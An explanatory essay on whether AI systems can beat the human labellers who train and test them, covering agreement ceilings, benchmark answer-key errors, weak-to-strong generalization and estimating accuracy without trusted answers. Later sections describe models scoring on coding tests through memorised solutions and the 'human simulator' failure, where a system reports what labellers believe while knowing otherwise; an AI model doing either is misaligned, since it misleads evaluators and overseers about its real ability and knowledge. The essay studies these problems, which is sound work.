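Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by simulating the annotators and using the same measure for both comparisons. Each simulated item is a number x, drawn from a bell curve around zero, and an annotator labels it "positive" with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). An item with x = 0 has a 50% chance of a positive label, and one with x = 2 has an 88% chance. Two annotators both labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled half of the 1,000 training items. A simple classifier learned from the training labels, then labelled the test items.

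Over 100 repetitions, the annotators matched each other with an average F1 of 0.58, and the classifier matched them with 0.67. Kappa was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the classifier and the annotators. The classifier did better because it always gives the more likely label. If an item gets a positive label 70% of the time, two annotators agree on it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a classifier that always answers "positive" agrees with each of them 70% of the time.

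Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by giving the annotators different thresholds, making them more or less consistent, and letting them use information the classifier lacked. In some runs, the classifier answered partly at random. It still came out ahead in 46 of the 54 combinations of settings. Most of its losses came when it both answered partly at random and lacked information the annotators had.

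Larger differences between the annotators' thresholds increased the classifier's lead. If one person counts every scratch over 1 mm and another counts only those over 3 mm, they disagree about every scratch in between. A classifier trained on both people's labels may settle on a threshold near 2 mm, so it would disagree with each of them on only part of that range.

The simulations show that agreement between annotators does not cap a classifier's score. They don't show that the classifier was right more often than the annotators, because the simulated items have no true answer, only a probability that an annotator will call them positive.

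### A better system or a better guess at the convention

Andrew Ng uses the same numbers to make the opposite point, that a program can beat the human baseline without recognising speech any better than people do. In his letter *Data-Centric AI Development*, the transcribers in his example write "um" 70% of the time and "erm" 30% of the time, so two of them agree 58% of the time. A program that always writes "um" scores 70%, which is 12 points above the human baseline.

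If the annotators instead answer a yes-or-no question that has a true answer, rather than transcribing the hesitation, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, they again agree on 58% of items and a perfect system scores 70%. These scores are identical to those in the transcription case, even though that system transcribed no better than people and this one answered every question correctly. Telling the two systems apart would require looking at what the annotators disagree about or finding other evidence.

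The way researchers combine votes can add its own convention to the answer key. In the GoEmotions collection of short texts, the final key kept an emotion if at least two annotators had chosen it. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes a comment by someone who was pleased because they had been "waiting since September". Two of the five people who read it chose approval, and no other emotion got two votes, so the key records approval even though the other three readers had not chosen it.

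GoEmotions reports that a language model trained on the final answer key, which was built from annotators' votes, reached an F1 of 0.46. Kucharski scored the individual annotators against the same key and found that the model did better than 87% of them. But the model did poorly on other collections of emotion labels until it was trained further on those labels. This suggests it had learned how this group's votes turned into a key, rather than a general ability to read emotions better than they could.

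### Medical tests on which doctors disagree

In medicine, a panel's majority opinion often serves as the answer key. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a key can show when the panel is divided. Suppose that 60% of doctors would give the majority answer on every X-ray in a test. A typical doctor then averages 60%, and someone who flips a coin averages 50%. With 100 X-rays, the doctor's chance of scoring at least 80% is about 2 in 100,000. If 90% would give the majority answer, the doctor is almost certain to score at least 80%, and the coin-flipper still averages 50%. If doctors are evenly split, the doctor also averages 50%.

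Elangovan and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Labels from five radiologists served as the answer key, and three other radiologists were scored against it. For support devices, a category that includes tubes and pacemakers, the three radiologists had an average F1 of 0.98 on images where the panel of five was unanimous, and Google's Gemini 3 had 0.76. On images where the panel split three to two, and the key was least reliable, the radiologists' average fell to 0.72 while Gemini 3 scored 0.75, so the model appeared slightly better than the radiologists.

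For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by only 0.02 overall but by 0.35 on the unanimous images. This result appears even more striking, but the size of the 0.35 gap is very uncertain because only six of the 162 unanimous images (3.7%) were positive. The comparison for support devices is much firmer because it rests on about 158 positive images.

A second data set, with about 200,000 breast scans from Germany, adds less evidence than its size suggests. No separate doctors were tested on it, so Elangovan and colleagues simulated one by picking at random from the labels used to create the answer key. On scans where both doctors had agreed, the simulated doctor was therefore certain to score 100%.

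Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when scores are below 80%. They reply to Richie and colleagues that a machine may outscore people on uncertain labels by chance, but chance does not explain an average lead over 100 simulations. They also claim that machines and people can both expect to score 60% when 60% of experts share the majority view. This holds only for a machine that answers like a randomly chosen expert. A machine that has learned what most experts would say will do better, as the program that always writes "um" does.

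Still, their advice would have exposed the weakness on support devices. But unanimous items are usually easy for people. If a machine could read faint shadows that radiologists disagree about, its advantage would appear mainly in the images this method treats as unreliable. The panel's votes can't show whether the machine has that ability, though a biopsy or a later diagnosis might.

### Errors in widely used test sets

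In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten well-known collections of images, text and audio for wrong labels. A classifier predicted each item's label, and software used the predictions to estimate how many labels were wrong and to flag the most suspicious ones. Five workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk checked each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where only a sample of the flagged items was checked. Workers could choose the original label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted the original label.

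On average, the workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors, and at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (sketches). In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%. A majority preferred the classifier's label for only about half of these. The other images showed what both labels named, showed neither, or produced no majority among the workers.

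The classifier also missed many faults. Experts later examined 1,934 ImageNet images, some flagged by the classifier and some not, and found a problem with 16% of the labels it hadn't flagged. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that closer to 20% of all the labels were wrong. This estimate counts incomplete labels as errors. In more than half of the unflagged images with problems, both of the labels on offer were correct. If a picture of a dog on a sofa is labelled only "sofa", a system that answers "dog" is still marked wrong.

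Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet systems largely unchanged. The order reversed only on the images that had a clear replacement label, about 2.9% of the set. A large network called NASNet was first on those images under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. None of these images were in the training set, so NASNet could not have memorised their labels. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning the patterns in people's mistakes, as the copying system does in the example above.

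That may be true, but the way the images were selected probably exaggerates the reversal. The software that suggested every corrected label used predictions from ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18. The images are therefore ones for which ResNet-50's prediction differed from the original label and people preferred the prediction. ResNet-50 came second under the corrected labels. A fairer test would use corrections that did not depend on any of the competing systems. In any case, the reversal would matter in practice only for data with many more labelling errors. According to Northcutt and colleagues, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%.

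### Errors in tests written by experts

Answer keys written by specialists can also contain errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, developed FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. It is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a researcher several hours and sometimes days. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

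A month later, Epoch AI released a second version. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. This is more than the AI-assisted review first flagged, perhaps because the later figure includes smaller faults.

The corrections to FrontierMath raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the new version as showing a significant increase in mathematical ability. But a model that took both versions scored higher on the second because the first answer key had marked correct answers wrong.

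Programming tests have a similar weakness even though a computer marks them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from real open-source projects. A system reads a bug report and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems to choose the 500. By early 2026 the best score had stalled at around 80%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was limits in the models or flaws in the problems.

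OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests requires a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a program that fixes the fault under any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, while its tests cover three.

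The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge and all the other problems were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best system scored 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed.

Some systems did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. For one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly placed it in a particular release of the software. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. A model that remembers the original code can therefore rank higher on such a test than a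 better programmer who has never seen it.

OpenAI switched to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and encouraged others to do the same. It withdrew the recommendation within months, after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a separate audit of the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Unclear standards for what counts as broken could explain much of the difference.

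The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a solver without it could not score much above 70%. Either some of the broken tasks can still be passed by a good guess, or the leading models had seen some of the original code, and the score alone doesn't show which.

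### Who finds the errors and who confirms them

AI systems helped with most of these audits, but people made the final decisions. A classifier chose which ImageNet labels to check, and Mechanical Turk workers judged them. An AI-assisted review flagged the FrontierMath problems before people reviewed them. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, o3's failures determined which problems the engineers reviewed. Kucharski also recounts how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took CORE-Bench, another benchmark for AI agents, and its answers revealed errors in the automatic grading. The model's score then rose.

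These cases bear on whether people can evaluate performance above human level, because those who confirmed an error had often missed it before. Three engineers, for example, had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified. When people agree that a system was right and the answer key was wrong, they recognise a better answer than the one they had recorded. A flawed key therefore limits the system's first score more than it limits what people can eventually establish.

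Reviewers usually look for errors in the answer key by checking only the system's answers that were marked wrong. This finds correct answers that the key rejected but misses wrong answers that it accepted, so the corrections can only raise the system's score. A fair audit also needs a random sample of the answers marked correct.

Reviewers can also be too willing to accept a machine's suggestion. On the same suspicious ImageNet images, the Mechanical Turk workers preferred the classifier's label in 24.7% of cases, while the experts preferred it in 17.7%. The experts more often decided that neither label was right. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each image and looked up unfamiliar categories, while the workers spent 5 seconds. Northcutt and colleagues think the experts may have known a better answer than the two labels they were shown.

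### What repairs cost

Careful checking takes a lot of time. At 67 seconds per image, two experts who each checked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would need about 1,900 hours in total, plus time to discuss disagreements. Five workers who each spent 5 seconds per image on the 5,440 images that a classifier had flagged needed only about 38 hours in total, but they never saw the errors the classifier had missed. The original selection of SWE-bench Verified required about 5,100 individual reviews, and the later audit required at least 828 more.

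Checking the hardest tests requires scarce experts as well as money. As systems learn to solve most questions, only the most difficult ones still distinguish the best systems. Few people can write those questions or recognise a wrong answer to them, and their number grows more slowly than the systems' abilities. If each of the 350 original FrontierMath problems took a mathematician four hours to check, checking them all would take 1,400 hours. A company that pays for this work also gets only part of the benefit, because its competitors can use the improved test too.

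On this view, evaluation is limited by the supply of expert judgement, and tests will lose their value faster than experts can replace them. The FrontierMath audit partly supports this argument, because many of the problems were faulty even though specialists had written and vetted them. But Epoch produced a corrected version about a month after announcing the flags, which weakens the argument by suggesting that AI assistance can help a limited number of experts do more. It helps most when an error is easy to confirm once pointed out, such as a missing assumption or a calculation mistake.

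### Who decides disputed items

Disputes about mathematics usually end when one side produces a proof or counterexample that the other accepts. In programming, the maintainers of a benchmark can rewrite an unclear task description so that it covers everything the tests check. This settles what counts as correct from then on, but it doesn't make earlier scores comparable with later ones.

When the answer key consists of opinions, someone has to settle disagreements. Northcutt and colleagues used the majority answer of five workers and removed images without a clear answer from their corrected scores. Their experts initially disagreed on 23% of the images they reviewed, then resolved those disagreements together. In the German breast-screening data, a third doctor decided when two doctors disagreed. Elangovan and colleagues argue that this third opinion should count as one more vote and not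 as the truth, since a different third doctor might have chosen the other answer.

The choice of judge can also favour a competitor. OpenAI paid for the audit of SWE-bench Verified, selected problems that its own model had failed, and sells models that compete on the test. The findings are more credible because OpenAI used at least six reviewers per problem and published examples, and anyone can check that the description of the get_annotation problem omits the name. A group with no model to sell would still be a better judge of the closer cases.

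The hardest errors to fix are those that many people make in the same way, such as calling a raven a crow. A machine can expose such an error by giving a different answer, but a machine trained on the same people's labels may have learned the error too, and then there is no disagreement to suggest that the label needs checking.

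## Whether a system can learn more than its human labellers know

In several experiments, machines have outperformed the people or programs that labelled their training data, even though training pushes a system towards wrong labels as well as right ones. If a photograph of a raven is labelled "crow", training pushes a system that answers "raven" towards "crow". People's mistakes can therefore limit what a machine learns from them, as well as what a test can show. Much of the gain in the experiments came from avoiding mistakes that varied from one label to the next. Mistakes that the labellers shared were much harder to avoid.

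### The argument for a cap

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human ratings usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on a system's performance when experts rate its proposed actions before seeing the results. They call this prejudgement, and it limits the system because a strategy that the rater underestimates gets no credit. A cook who reads a recipe and predicts a dry cake is prejudging it. The objection doesn't apply to human judgements of consequences, such as a report from someone who has eaten the cake.

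Silver and Sutton also give a historical example. A system trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. More answers from the same period would only have repeated the same ideas. People got beyond those ideas by forming hypotheses and testing them.

The argument can be proved for an idealised learner. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider a system with unlimited data from several teachers, each equally likely to answer any question. Standard training produces a system that gives each answer exactly as often as the teachers do. Its average score is the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best teacher's. If one teacher is right 60% of the time and another 80%, the system is right 70% of the time.

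The proof assumes that the system gives each answer as often as its teachers do, including wrong answers. It does not apply to a system that always gives its teachers' most common answer.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose three annotators answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right on 89.6%, more often than any single annotator. With five such annotators the figure is 94.2%, and it approaches 100% as more are added.

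If a shared misconception explains all of the three annotators' mistakes, they are all wrong about the same 20% of items, so the majority is right 80% of the time however many people vote. Real errors are usually a mixture of shared and independent ones. Suppose the misconception affects 10% of the items, and each annotator makes enough independent mistakes on the rest to bring their overall accuracy down to 80%. A majority of three is then right on 86.9% of the items, and adding more annotators with the same misconception cannot raise this above 90%.

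A system often sees only one label per item, but it can still average the labels of similar items. For example, a program might call a phone scratched if the mark on it is longer than some cut-off. Suppose the correct cut-off is 2 mm, and the labeller gets a random fifth of the pictures wrong. Moving the cut-off to 2.5 mm would change the program's answers only for marks between 2 and 2.5 mm. Four in five of the labels there are "scratched", so the program would disagree with most of them. With enough pictures, the cut-off that fits the labels best is therefore 2 mm. The program then agrees with only 80% of the labels but is right about every phone. If the labeller instead overlooks every scratch under 3 mm, the best fit is 3 mm, and more pictures labelled by the same person won't change that.

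A neural network can have enough parameters to memorise each wrong label instead of averaging the errors out. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, nevertheless proved that certain networks reach the Bayes error for the correct labels as the data grow without limit. Their result applies when errors are equally likely to produce any of the wrong labels and the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, just under 90% of the labels can be wrong. At exactly 90%, each example is equally likely to receive any of the ten labels, so the labels carry no information about the correct answer.

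### Clinicians and the formulas that imitated them

Psychologists found a real case long before modern neural networks. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using only each patient's scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Each clinician had rated how psychotic each of 861 patients seemed. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to those ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

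When Goldberg compared the results with the diagnoses, 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Formulas built on data from a tenth of the patients and tested on the rest were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. Goldberg's explanation is that a formula always rates the same scores in the same way, while clinicians sometimes don't because they get bored, tired or distracted.

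However, the gain in correlation between ratings and diagnoses was small. The correlation is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Typical formula fitted to a clinician | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Best formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

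Averaging the 29 clinicians had already removed most of the random error, which explains why a formula fitted to their average did not improve on it. But the average was still well below 0.46, which suggests that the clinicians tended to misjudge the importance of the same scales. Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that an imitation of the judges will keep any misconceptions they share.

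One formula reached 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the best clinician. Without the diagnoses, though, nobody could have known which of the 29 formulas to choose.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, lists several studies that repeated the result and one that seemed to contradict it, in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their formulas 72%. But several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After Goldberg rescaled them, 72% of the formulas beat their officers, so the formulas' success depended on someone putting the inputs into a suitable form.

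It is also unclear how much of the formulas' accuracy comes from the clinicians' skill. For graduate admissions, Dawes gave equal weight to test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college. The sum correlated 0.48 with the ratings that students later received from their teachers, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee, although the committee's figure comes from only 23 students. If equal weights work this well, a formula may beat a clinician mainly because it is consistent, and the clinician's weights may matter little. The experts would then contribute mainly by choosing the right measures and knowing whether a high score is good or bad.

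### Training on labels that are mostly wrong

Neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong if the errors are random. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Some of the random labels are right by chance, so the correct digit gets about 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong digit gets about 10. A network trained on this data recognised 91% of new digits.

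Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, changed each MNIST training label to a random wrong digit with a fixed probability. The network's error rate was 1.01% with clean labels, 2.29% with half of them wrong and 8.23% with 80% wrong. In the last case, the network was right almost 92% of the time even though only 20% of its training labels were correct.

Label noise increases the amount of data needed. With 10 random labels for each clean one, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, or 22,000 examples in total. With 50 random labels for each clean one, it needed 10,000 clean labels, or about 510,000 examples in total.

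In another experiment, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong labels more common than others. Performance fell only slightly until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. At that point the network can no longer learn from the labels which of the two is correct.

In all these experiments, a computer assigned the wrong labels regardless of the image, so a clear 7 was as likely to be mislabelled as a smudged one. People make more mistakes on smudged digits, and different people often make the same mistakes. So although these results disprove the claim that a student can never be more accurate than its teacher, they provide little evidence of how far a system can surpass human teachers.

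Guan and colleagues also used human labels, in this case doctors' grades of diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. Two doctors gave the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw the same image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time, so there was plenty of random error to remove. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion disagreed with a panel of three retinal specialists on 23.83% of test images. The best version instead predicted the grade each of the 31 doctors would give and learned how much weight to give each prediction. Its error rate was lower, partly because it could give less weight to unreliable doctors.

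### A chess program stronger than its teachers

Chess offers a test with real human errors and an independent measure of success, because the rules determine who wins. Zhang and colleagues trained three programs to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. One program saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The researchers did not give the programs the rules or show them the board.

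The programs estimate how likely the people in their data would be to play each possible next move. A setting called the temperature determines how they choose among the moves. At a temperature of 1, a program plays each move with its estimated probability. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move, and 15% make each of four different blunders. At temperature 1 the program blunders 60% of the time, but near 0 it almost always plays the right move.

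At a temperature of 0.001, the programs trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93% of the points under the usual formula, so the gain over the 1000-rated players was large. At temperature 1 the gain disappeared, as expected from the proof about perfect imitation. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in a few positions.

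The program trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them even at the lowest temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players make many different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often a good one. Stronger players choose more similar moves and may make the same mistakes as each other. The researchers liken a 1000-rated player to a noisy 1500-rated player, but they say that a 1500-rated player is not like a noisy 2000-rated one. The players' choices did become less varied as the rating limit rose. But the researchers could measure this only in positions that occur in many games, mostly in openings and endgames, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

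Zhang and colleagues claim only that the programs removed errors, and say they found no evidence of solutions beyond the reach of a human expert. Many people can play at a rating of 1500. The result shows that a system can play better than everyone who supplied its training data, but the better moves were already in that data.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

A model can also outperform its teacher by means other than averaging. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested how much a large language model could learn from small ones standing in for human labellers. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, on which it made many mistakes. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to set a ceiling for the student's performance.

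The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor. Later papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) use the same procedure and measure.

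The students in the GPT-4 family almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
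| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the gap was small | training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% | extra training on text without preference labels, though a large gap remained |

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student has already learned the relevant distinctions from the huge amount of text in its earlier training. A model trained on millions of reviews can already distinguish praise from complaint. Flawed labels are then enough to show the student which distinction to use, and it applies that distinction more accurately than the supervisor could.

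The experiment is limited evidence about surpassing people, because people wrote the text from which the student learned, and many of them could do the tasks better than the small supervisor. The student learned more than its labeller knew, but not necessarily more than people know. Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out of a future system, because human text will not contain examples of it.

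The weak result on preferences matters most in practice because companies train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train chatbots to produce answers that the model scores highly. Burns and colleagues conclude that this method may work poorly for systems much more capable than the people who rate them. Random mistakes in the recorded preferences are unlikely to explain the low PGR, because with two possible answers they shrink the student's lead and the whole gap by the same factor, leaving the ratio unchanged.

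The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the flawed labels more closely. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that point required the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers because larger models have more capacity to copy them.

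Later work has clarified the conditions. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) tested the method on images and found that the PGR fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student. This is discouraging if people fall further behind the systems they supervise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived upper and lower limits on the student's errors, which show that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and that the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

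The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a student that predicts quantities beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. For example, suppose four objects all weigh 10 kg, and a teacher estimates 9, 13, 10 and 12 kg. The student can learn only one weight for all four, so it learns the average, 11 kg. The teacher's average squared error is (1 + 9 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 3.5, and the student's is 1. The average squared difference between their estimates is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5, which equals the improvement. The student's remaining error comes from learning the teacher's tendency to guess 1 kg too high on average. The student benefited from correctly assuming that the objects all weigh the same, an assumption the teacher did not use.

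### Other ways for an imitator to get ahead

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists five ways an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. One is by removing noise. Another is specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. No single person knows both subjects as well, but each answer could have come from a human expert.

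A system can go further by combining what different people know. Suppose Ann has observed that x + y + z = 10 and x − y + z = 6. She can work out that y = 2, but not what x and z are. Ben has observed that x + y + z = 10 and x + y − z = 4, so he can work out that z = 3, but not what x and y are. A system trained on both records can find that x = 5 and calculate that x − y − z = 0, which neither of them could do alone. A practical example would be translation between two languages when no living person speaks both, though Cunningham knew of no confirmed case.

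A system may also start from better assumptions, as the student with the four weights did. If astronomers record planetary positions but miss a cycle in the records, a system that looks for cycles could make better predictions from the same data. This weakens the historical argument about the errors of past ages. The astronomers' theories may all be wrong in the same way while their observations are accurate, and a system trained on the observations need not repeat the theories' errors.

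Finally, people have tacit knowledge, which they can use but not explain. Someone may recognise a good summary without being able to write one. A system can learn to predict such judgements and then search for a text that people would rate highly. In one study Cunningham cites, people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, but the human writers may not have been trying to write what the raters wanted.

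Cunningham thinks a system trained to imitate people can easily make smaller errors than the average person, or than the best single person. Beating whoever is best on each question is much harder, and removing noise or combining specialists is not enough. Cunningham found no clear example of a language model that had reached this level by imitation, and notes that many benchmarks could not have revealed one because their answers came from people. More recent successes don't settle whether imitation can do this, because language models now also learn from answers that a computer can check, as Silver and Sutton recommend.

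Imitation can also produce a system that is worse than the people it imitates. People may leave much of what they have seen unrecorded, or write confidently about subjects they don't understand. If Ann and Ben both answered every question, guessing at those they hadn't investigated, the system might learn the average of their beliefs. It would then do worse than Ann on the questions she had investigated, and worse than Ben on his. On a topic like astrology, the people who write the most may be the least reliable.

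### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeller

Even if a system has learned something that people don't know, its answers may not reflect it. Cunningham imagines a language model that has learned an undiscovered pattern in the movements of Venus. If someone asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model might give the astronomers' prediction, because that is what usually follows such a question in its training text. If it is given the beginning of an observation record for that date instead, it might complete the record with the better prediction.

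Labels that record people's beliefs cannot by themselves stop a system from learning to predict those beliefs instead of reporting the truth. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 under the name Eliciting Latent Knowledge. Suppose radiologists label 10,000 X-rays and get 500 of them wrong, always because they miss the same kind of faint shadow. A system that correctly reports whether there is a tumour will disagree with 500 labels, while one that predicts what the radiologists would say can agree with all 10,000. Training therefore favours predicting the radiologists' answers, even if the system can detect the faint shadows. Burns and colleagues call this kind of failure the "human simulator".

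If the 500 errors were random, neither system could predict them, and both would fit the labels equally well. Correct labels on easy images would not distinguish the two systems either, because the radiologists judge those images correctly. Which behaviour the system learns would then depend on which is easier to learn. Distinguishing them requires evidence from cases where the radiologists are wrong, such as biopsies of patients with faint shadows.

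The weak-to-strong experiments give some reason for optimism, since larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. But Burns and colleagues point out that their students may not have already learned what errors small language models make. A future system will have been trained on a vast amount of text about what people believe and why, so it may be able to predict human errors much more easily.

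The remedy that worked best on the language tasks may not help here. It rewards a student for being confident in its own answer even when the label differs, which is useful if the student is confident about the tumour. But if the student has learned to predict what the radiologists would say, it may be just as confident in that prediction, and the reward would reinforce it.

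## Estimating accuracy without trusted answers

Biopsies can reveal which X-rays the radiologists misread, but many tasks have no such check, and any of the available labels may be wrong. Agreement between labels is still evidence of accuracy, because people who work independently tend to give the same answer when they are right and different answers when they are wrong. Several methods use this to estimate accuracy without any trusted answers. Each has to assume something about how the errors are related, and its estimate is unreliable if that assumption is wrong.

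### An upper limit for the annotators

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, by Qiongkai Xu, Christian Walder and Chenchen Xu, proposes a way to show that a classifier is more accurate than human annotators using only the annotators' labels. The method is to calculate the highest accuracy the annotators could have and the lowest accuracy the classifier could have. If the classifier's minimum is above the annotators' maximum, the classifier is more accurate.

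The annotators' maximum comes from how often they agree. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, are both right on 81% of items, so they agree on at least 81%. Conversely, if two equally accurate annotators agree on exactly 81% of items, neither can be right more than 90% of the time. For a group:

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between pairs)

The argument assumes that an annotator is at least as likely to be right about an item when another annotator is right about it as when the other is wrong. This is usually true, since some items are easier for everyone, but it can fail for specialists. Suppose half the pictures in a test show birds and half show mammals. One annotator gets every bird right and every mammal wrong, and the other does the reverse. They never agree, so the formula puts their accuracy at zero, although each is right half the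 time.

This limit still holds when annotators share errors. If they all mistake ravens for crows, they agree more often, which raises the limit and makes it harder for a classifier to exceed.

The formula above is only approximate when some annotators are better than others. If one annotator is always right and the other is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of items, and the formula gives a maximum average accuracy of 77%, below their actual average of 80%. The version that Xu, Walder and Xu prove also counts each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. For this pair it gives √((1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4), or 89%. For five annotators who agree on 81% of items, the proven version gives 92% and the approximate one 90%. The difference disappears as the number of annotators grows.

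### A lower limit for the classifier

The classifier's minimum accuracy is its rate of agreement with the annotators' pooled label, such as their majority vote. Suppose the pooled labels are right on 90 of 100 items, and a classifier matches 88 of those 90. On the other ten, it gives the true answer six times, repeats the wrong label three times and makes a different mistake once. It then agrees with 91 labels but is right on 94 items, so its agreement rate understates its accuracy. If it had instead repeated the wrong label six times and been right three times, it would have agreed with 94 labels but been right on only 91 items.

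Agreement with the pooled label is therefore a safe minimum for the classifier's accuracy only if, when that label is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to give the right answer as the same wrong one. Xu, Walder and Xu call this a mild assumption because even random guessing satisfies it. Someone who guesses at random among five answers is equally likely to pick the right answer and the pooled label's wrong one.

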